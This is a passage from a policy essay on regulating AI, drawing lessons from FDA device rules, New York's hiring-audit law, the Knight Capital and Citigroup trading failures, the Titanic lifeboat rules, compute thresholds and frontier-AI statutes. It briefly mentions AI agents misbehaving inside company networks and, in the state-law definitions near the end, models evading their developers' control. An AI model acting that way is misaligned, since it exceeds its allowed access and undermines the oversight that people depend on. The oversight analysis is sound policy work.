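The FDA has no separate regulatory route for generative AI. It generally starts from the manufacturer's intended use. A chatbot sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device, but the same model sold as a general assistant usually isn't, even if thousands of people ask it about their moles.

US law also exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on such software and widened the range of products it would not regulate. Software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment advice doesn't qualify for the exemption.

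Generative AI is hard to fit into the FDA's rules for medical devices. The agency's advisers discussed it in November 2024, and in November 2025 they considered chatbots for mental health, a use for which the FDA had not authorised any generative device. Testers can compare a stroke detector's few possible answers with the correct diagnosis, but a therapy chatbot can say almost anything over hundreds of messages, and experts may disagree about which replies are harmful. A company that builds a device on somebody else's model may also not control when that model changes, so it may struggle to promise the FDA that every update will follow an agreed plan.

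Because the FDA focuses on intended use, it does not have to regulate every general-purpose model, but the riskier product can end up with less oversight. A company that tests a chatbot and markets it for diagnosis has to satisfy the FDA, while a company whose general chatbot gives the same advice to far more people may not have to.

### What general-purpose models lack

For narrow systems, the record supports exact rules where people agree on the right behaviour, as long as someone also tests each important update. The tests have to cover the people around the system as well as the software, as the remote worker's wrong answer showed. Regulators have turned to safety cases where situations vary too much for a list of tests, as in city driving, but safety cases are too new in this field to have proved themselves.

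Both kinds of rule benefit from limits on where the AI operates or what it does, which general-purpose models don't have. Regulation 157 could leave out cyclists because the cars stay on motorways. A change control plan can require a fixed score because the program looks for one disease. Regulators can still test a general-purpose model for particular dangers, but they can't test it for every use.

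Failures of AI agents are also harder for outsiders to see. Bystanders can see a car pass a school bus, and in Austin the buses had cameras. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's network, the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. A duty to report only actual damage would miss many of these events, as NHTSA's crash-reporting rule missed the school bus incidents, so developers would have to report near misses too.

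Waymo could update every affected car within two weeks because it owned them all. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do much the same. But if a developer has published its model for anyone to download, it can't retrieve the copies, and a recall would reach only the users who chose to install the new version.

The largest difference is how much harm the first failure can do. Waymo's cars passed school buses many times without hitting a child, which gave school officials and NHTSA time to respond. Faulty medical software can hurt patients before a recall, but it usually hurts a limited number. Regulators can accept failures of that size as a way to learn, but not a catastrophe.

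## Whether firms comply and regulators notice: hiring and trading algorithms

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's violations, so nobody had to rely on the company's account. A job applicant rejected by a program has no such evidence. She may not know that a program scored her, and she can't see how it scored anyone else. New York City wrote an unusually precise rule to address this problem, but few employers have visibly complied with it. Financial regulators also have detailed rules for trading programs. Trading failures show up within minutes, yet two large firms went without important safeguards for a year or more before an expensive mistake revealed that they were missing.

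### What New York's hiring law requires

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in New York City. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two public hearings on the detailed rules, according to CIO Dive.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the law's three main duties. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

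The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

For example, suppose a program screens 1,000 men and 800 women, and sends 300 of the men and 180 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is

22.5% ÷ 30% = 0.75

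The men's ratio is 1 because they are the most-selected group. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under a rule of thumb from 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might lose a discrimination case. The law requires employers to have the ratio measured and published, and relies on applicants, journalists and courts to act on the result.

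The city also allows several employers to share an audit that pools their data, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a tool selects half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women who apply to a large employer, but 60 of 200 men and only 30 of 200 women who apply to a small one. At the small employer, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool selects 560 of 1,200 men and 530 of 1,200 women, so the ratio is about 0.95. The small employer can post the pooled figure if it contributed its data to the audit.

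The auditor has a good deal of discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different results even though the formula is exact.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

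An employer that gives a program's score 50% of the weight and an interview 30% is therefore covered. If the employer gives each 40%, it can argue that it needs no audit because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. The program might be just as biased and still determine who gets many of the jobs.

Outsiders can't check these weights, and recruiters may not know them either. A manager who looks at a score before reading an application may believe she gives both equal weight when she usually follows the score. The employer initially decides whether the law applies and doesn't have to explain that decision publicly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

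For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers to test what an applicant could find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one and decided the definition didn't cover it. A student could also have missed a report that was hard to find. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an employer for which no audit was found could be either obeying or breaking the law.

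The rate of compliance with the duty to publish is very uncertain. Eighteen published audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 15% if it covered 120. An investigator who can see only the employers' websites can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Publishing a ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer that gets one has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to change how it describes the tool's role in its decisions. The law has done some good only if the employer stops using the tool, and that would leave no public trace.

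A small change to the rule would make it clearer why an employer has posted nothing. The city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank candidates to register the software and explain any exemption it claims. This would raise costs for employers, including many whose tools do no harm. But inspectors would have a list to check, and they could punish a false explanation more easily than a missing web page.

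### What the state's auditors found

In a December 2025 audit, New York State's Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

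The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. The city might have rejected some of these after a full investigation. But the gap is hard to explain as a difference of opinion, because the city's reviewers had not used their own formal investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

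The city's choice of companies was another weakness. It took its 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them as companies that had posted audits. The city was therefore less likely to examine a company that ignored the law completely than one that had tried to follow it.

Random inspections would be a better way to find such companies. If 10% of covered employers were breaking the law, a random sample of 30 would include at least one offender about 96% of the time:

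1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%

The inspectors would still need staff to ask how each employer used its software, because the employer's website wouldn't show this. Kaplow expected a detailed rule to take little work to apply, but it saves the most work when the relevant facts are public.

The penalty also deters less when violations are unlikely to be detected. A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. If a proper audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would pay for it if the yearly chance of being caught was above about 3.7%. Actual penalties may be well below the maximum, and the chance would then have to be higher.

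The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to investigate why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its lack of evidence is therefore not a strong reason to think that firms comply.

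### Changes in 2026

The city's enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over the department early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming the technology they used. Its largest settlement that autumn, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring tools.

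In May 2026, city council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department. According to Hoodline (2026), the office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement action. This would help people who suspect a tool treated them unfairly, but most rejected applicants have no way to form that suspicion.

Other states have designed their laws differently. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. Illinois employers can't avoid that duty by giving the program slightly less weight, but someone has to prove the effect, and the law doesn't require the annual audit that might reveal it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly modeled on New York's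 but requires detailed notices instead of audits, which are harder to check but reveal more about bias.

### The market access rule

Trading programs can send thousands of orders before a person notices a mistake. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges. It combines a broad management duty with some specific controls. The broker must maintain a system "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its access to the market. Before an order goes out, the system must be able to stop:

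- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker chooses the limits. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

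Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, customers' orders activated the old function, which divided each order into smaller ones and sent them out. It should have stopped once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

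While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function there as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The market access rule had been in force for about a year. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, states that Knight did not adequately check orders as they left the router, for example by comparing them with incoming orders. Knight also had no overall capital limit that automatically stopped trading. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's main risk monitor relied on a person to watch the screen and remember the limits.

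A functioning capital limit would have reduced Knight's loss. Knight accumulated about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, for a total of $6.65 billion. If the total grew steadily, a limit of $500 million would have stopped the orders after about three and a half minutes, and if the losses grew in proportion, Knight would have lost about $35 million. Like the safety factor in the boiler code, the limit would have worked without anyone having foreseen the combination of a missed server, a reused switch and a nine-year-old function.

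The SEC also noted that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. It didn't list that precaution among the rule's specific controls, so it relied on the broad duty to manage risk. Knight had also ignored a warning from its own system, which sent staff 97 emails before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and an error with the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

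Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. But it mainly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the order router failed. When Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk had used test data in the live market, it fixed that problem but did not review its protection against mistaken orders in general. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

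This counts against the idea that specific rules produce compliance on their own. The rule's text specified two of the missing controls, and an examiner who asked to see the capital limit demonstrated could have found that it didn't stop any orders. The case also shows the limits of a management duty, since Knight carried out reviews and still missed the danger.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

European Union rules that took effect in 2018 go further on testing. Firms must test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, keep the test system separate from live trading, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also check once a year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

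On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. A data feed was down that morning, so the program used −1 as the price. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

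The system produced 711 warnings in a window that displayed 18 at a time. Without scrolling down, the trader dismissed all the warnings that could be dismissed. Two automatic blocks that no trader could override stopped $248 billion of the order, and other controls stopped another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. Further controls suspended most of that while it was trading. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes later.

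The controls kept more than 99% of the order from being sold, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss.

One of the blocks that worked was a $2 billion limit on each share. A trader could have stayed just below that limit on all 349 shares in the basket and still sent an order for almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had an automatic limit on a basket's total value since 2013, but the London desk had none. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. London did have a warning at $100 million for the whole basket, but the trader could override it, and that morning it could not display the basket's value because of the missing data. A good rule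 would require the system to block an order whose value it can't calculate.

Citigroup had also weakened one of its controls. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, it let a share's price move by 15%, rather than 5%, before trading in that share was suspended, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. Being able to shut off an algorithm is also of little use if nobody knows there is a problem. The desk that normally watched for problems was short of staff on a public holiday, and the team covering for it didn't realise that the falling market had anything to do with Citigroup. Another team sent an email about the trades 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

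The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, after a discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. Within 11 days of the accident, Citigroup had installed a limit of $4 billion on whole baskets in London and cut the limit for each share to $250 million.

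The FCA based its case on broad duties to act with care and to have effective controls, so it didn't need to have predicted that a basket limit would be missing. Citigroup's New York desk already had such a limit, which made it difficult for the bank to argue that nobody could have thought of one. But the same duties had applied before the accident, and they had not led the bank to copy the limit from one office to the other in nine years.

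### Who sees the breach and who pays

Harm from a trading error is easy to observe because exchanges record every order, other traders see prices move, and the firm's own accounts soon show the loss. A missing safeguard is much harder to see. According to the SEC, Knight's controls had been inadequate for more than a year before August 2012. The rules were meant to work in advance, but regulators brought both cases only after the firms had lost money.

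Bias in a hiring tool can remain hidden even after it has done harm. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which may have had a good reason. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants, and the employer or the tool's supplier holds the data needed to do that. By the time a researcher or a court establishes that the tool discriminates, it may have turned people away for years.

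Trading and hiring errors also harm different people. Knight came close to bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm. Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss. Some other investors bought or sold at prices that the errors had distorted, but both firms had strong financial reasons to avoid a repeat. When an employer wrongly rejects a qualified woman, she loses the job, and the employer doesn't know that it has missed a good employee.

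A trading firm therefore mainly needs protection from its own mistakes, and automatic limits suit that purpose. Regulators could improve these limits by having examiners send test orders that the system should reject. An employer may benefit from not examining its hiring tool, so enforcement there depends more on inspectors who can demand data and on a definition that the employer can't interpret in its own favour.

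Automatic limits could also help contain AI agents, which can cause harm as fast as a trading program, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that the limits work. Audits of frontier developers could provide that confirmation if the regulator can recognise a bad audit. New York's reviewers mostly failed to do so with 32 much simpler audits.

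## Whether rules can be written and revised fast enough

A firm can fully obey an outdated rule and still be unprepared. When the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, it had more lifeboat places than British law required, but only enough for about half the people on board.

### The Titanic and the lifeboat table

In 1894 the Board of Trade, the British government department responsible for shipping, issued a table that tied lifeboats to a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of the space inside it. Bigger ships needed more boats, but the table ended with a row for ships of "10,000 and upwards". The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, worked out what that row required of the Titanic. The ship needed boats with a volume of at least 5,500 cubic feet, plus three-quarters more because it carried emigrants. At 10 cubic feet per person, that came to

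5,500 × 1.75 ÷ 10 ≈ 962 places

The Titanic measured 46,328 tons. It had 1,178 places for the 2,201 people on board, and it could lawfully have carried 3,547.

The largest emigrant steamer in 1894 was only 12,952 tons, so the drafters saw no need to extend the lifeboat table. But the rules were weak even when new, because they never required a lifeboat place for everyone, as a minister's account in Hansard (1912) shows. Tonnage was also a poor proxy for the number of people. If the requirement had kept growing in proportion to tonnage, the Titanic would have needed about 4,460 places, over 900 more than the number of people it could legally carry.

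Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, gave the inquiry his reasons for not changing the table. Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, and newer ships were stronger and had wireless. He thought a crew could not quickly launch many more than 16 boats. Shipowners were also voluntarily exceeding the legal minimum, and he believed the state should not intervene while they did. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, thought these were strong reasons but decided that they didn't justify leaving the table unchanged for 18 years.

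The Board had started revising the table in February 1911, after a question in Parliament. Its principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have given the Titanic almost 2,500 lifeboat places, though he also suggested a large reduction for ships with good watertight compartments. The Board then consulted an advisory committee, whose proposal would have allowed a ship like the Titanic, with watertight compartments and wireless, to sail with 830 places, according to the inquiry's chapter on the *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*. The Board spent months experimenting with lifeboat dimensions and replied to the committee the day after the ship sank.

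A faster revision would therefore have achieved nothing if the Board had followed its advisers. The inquiry's *Recommendations* addressed the real problem by requiring lifeboat places for everyone a ship was meant to carry, except in special cases, so the rule would not go out of date as ships grew. More places alone would not have been enough, since many boats left partly empty and only about 710 people survived. The inquiry also recommended more frequent boat drills and enough trained crew to handle the boats.

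### How proxies go out of date

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. An underinclusive rule misses conduct it should cover, as the lifeboat table did. An overinclusive rule covers harmless conduct. In 2011, for example, Nevada defined self-driving cars so broadly that its new law applied to ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

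New technology can turn a good proxy into a bad one. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which could help other countries design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by their theoretical speed, measured in millions of operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, finally to 85,000.

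The final figure was about 436 times the first, roughly a doubling every year, so officials could evidently change a number quickly. By the late 1990s, however, anyone could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on a single machine could work after that, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

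Training-compute thresholds in AI law resemble the supercomputer limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the total, and the Act imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A fixed threshold can become too narrow and too broad at the same time. Suppose a developer needs 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to give a model a dangerous ability, and better methods halve this amount every year. After two years, a model with the same ability will no longer exceed California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Computing also gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run of that size that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, so the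 threshold will also cover many models that are no longer among the most capable.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute was already failing as a proxy. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when given more computing power to work through a question. A threshold for training compute does not count that computing power. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.

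Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training. A developer may use one model to generate data for another, restart a run that failed, or let a model keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that regulators could reasonably treat each case in several ways, that states may choose different ones, and that developers may design models to stay just below the threshold.

They would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. This would cover a large developer's small models and its internal work, and a company's spending is harder to disguise than one model's training. But spending is also a proxy for risk, and the rule would miss a small company that cheaply adapted a published model for a dangerous purpose.

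The EU has some ways to correct its threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model has none. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

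### How long a test stays informative

A rule could use test scores instead of compute, but recent tests of AI ability have gone out of date within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released the hardest level of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch said the level no longer distinguished between the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected and shortened the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

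ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, lasted an even shorter time. The best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% on the same day with other software, which used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model remembers. If a law required extra safeguards for models scoring above 90%, whether GPT-6 Astra needed them would depend on which software was used.

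Both tests measure general ability, not danger. A test of whether an agent tries to break into other computers might stay useful for longer, because a more capable model would not necessarily fail it. Regulators would still have to keep adding new situations.

### What could change in 30 months

Suppose an agency takes 30 months to write a rule. METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says this length has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow during the rulemaking by a factor of

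2<sup>30 ÷ 4</sup> = 2<sup>7.5</sup> ≈ 181

If a model could handle one-hour tasks when the agency started, its successors would be able to handle 181-hour tasks, or about four and a half weeks of full-time work. The agency might have designed its safeguards for a program that a supervisor checks every hour, while companies let the new models work unsupervised for days.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, the factor would be about 20. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could directly confirm most of the projected growth. The tasks come mainly from software and related technical work. A model that succeeds half the time may also be far too unreliable for unsupervised use.

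Some rules can stay useful as AI models become able to do longer tasks. A requirement to keep a model off the internet during training could remain useful whether the model can work for an hour or a month, as long as the isolation holds. A rule that lists the exact steps of a safety test would probably need revising more often.

### Europe's late standards

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, are quite general. For example, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy. The law leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

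The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for these standards in 2023. They were due by August 2025, but in April of that year Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that committee members often struggled to agree on what new standards should cover. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission's own guidance was also late. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that companies deserved the same extra time that policymakers had given themselves.

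In October 2025, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, leaving any remaining comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers companies' quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it counts as a harmonised standard under the Act from 14 October 2026.

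By then, lawmakers had postponed the duties. The European Commission had proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), set fixed dates. The law's stated reasons for the delay include late standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

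| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay may have permanent effects. The high-risk duties generally won't apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless a system's design later changes significantly. A company therefore has 16 more months to launch a hiring tool that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

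The requirements that the EU delayed were broad, and the committees had to agree on how to apply them to very different products, so the delay doesn't show that specific rules take too long. The Act's outright bans, which needed no technical standards, took effect on schedule in February 2025. The Omnibus added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

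The new bans define the prohibited result precisely but leave some flexibility about how to prevent it. A provider may not market a system designed to produce such images. It also may not market one that foreseeably produces them unless the system has reasonable safeguards, which should follow the state of the art. Lawmakers therefore didn't have to choose a particular filter that might soon be obsolete.

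Colorado has had similar trouble with a broad law. In 2024, it passed an AI Act to protect people from discrimination when AI systems help make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027.

### Rules that take days

Aviation regulators can make detailed rules much faster. An airworthiness directive legally requires operators to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part, and often includes exact instructions and a deadline. In an emergency, the regulator can issue one without first asking for public comment.

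On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down during a flight. The investigation pointed to a flight-control computer in which intense solar radiation might corrupt data. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to install a safe version of that computer before the aircraft flew passengers again. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, and most needed only a return to earlier software. Airlines fixed nearly all of them within days.

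But a fast directive can still be inadequate. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a faulty sensor caused the tail to push the nose down. The directive didn't mention MCAS, the software responsible, or require any change to it. It still relied on pilots to respond as Boeing had assumed they would. A second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

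Directives are quick partly because the regulator has already approved the design, airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults, and each aircraft has a registered owner. Manufacturers also usually develop the repair. An AI regulator would need similar information about which companies run a model and what has gone wrong, as well as the power to order changes. Directives mostly prevent known failures from happening again, so they offer less protection where the first failure could be catastrophic.

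Legislatures can make rules quicker to change by delegating details to an agency. When the Commission amends the AI Act's compute threshold, for example, the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. Software updates avoid even this wait if they stay within a plan the FDA has already approved.

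US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final version. They can skip some of these steps for good cause, or issue an interim rule and take comments afterwards. The Commerce Department used one of these faster routes after Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to comply with the October 2022 export limits while keeping them useful to Chinese buyers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the department announced a stricter rule on 17 October 2023 and brought it into force in less than a week, but by then a year had passed since the original limits.

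An agency's power to revise rules quickly also has to hold up in court. In 2024, the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Congress would therefore do better to state which thresholds and test methods an AI agency may change.

### The price of moving faster

Skipping steps to write a rule faster can weaken the claim that the rule is fair. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the European committee writing the AI standards warned that the accelerated process could undermine consensus and cause serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, and that everyone can still comment during the public consultation. But a company that raises a valid objection at that stage may have to follow the flawed version until the next version is published.

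Discretionary action also makes planning harder. The US government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's new models after three weeks, according to an opinion piece in the Observer. The piece argues that a company can plan around a demanding law more easily than around a power that officials may suddenly use. The criticism is fair, but Europe's written law was not very predictable either. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties it postponed were due to start. Companies that had paid to prepare early gained little from it, and their competitors learned that they could benefit from waiting.

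Delegating the detail to experts may give industry too much influence. In January 2025, according to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the AI committee. CEN-CENELEC says the committee has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including small firms, academics and civil-society groups. But participants may not have equal influence, because a large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, while a charity may struggle to send one.

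Governments could pay for independent experts to take part and require the committee to explain any decision to set a weaker standard than careful companies already meet. That comparison would have exposed the problem with the 1911 lifeboat proposal. The advisory committee would have accepted lifeboat places for 830 people on a large ship with wireless and watertight compartments, although the Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, already had boats for about 975. The committee's members included a former head of the shipyard that was building the Titanic and the leader of a seamen's union.

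## What the laws and bills on frontier AI require

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier AI developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it. None of these laws sets a minimum level of safety, so they contain no fixed standard that could go out of date as the lifeboat table did. The European Union's AI Act requires more, and so would some of the bills before Congress.

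### One template in three states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same template.

They define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

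California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. The most specific safety item concerns securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The statute specifies what to protect and from what, but the developer decides how strong the protection should be.

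The law also requires the developer to explain how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer itself judges whether the mitigations are adequate.

Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks can penalise those that promise more. Suppose one developer promises to run 1,000 trials before each release and runs 900, while another promises 100 and runs 100. The first faces a fine for breaking its framework, although it ran nine times as many trials. A developer can also lower its promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its unconditional commitment to pause, but it would have required the company to explain the change publicly.

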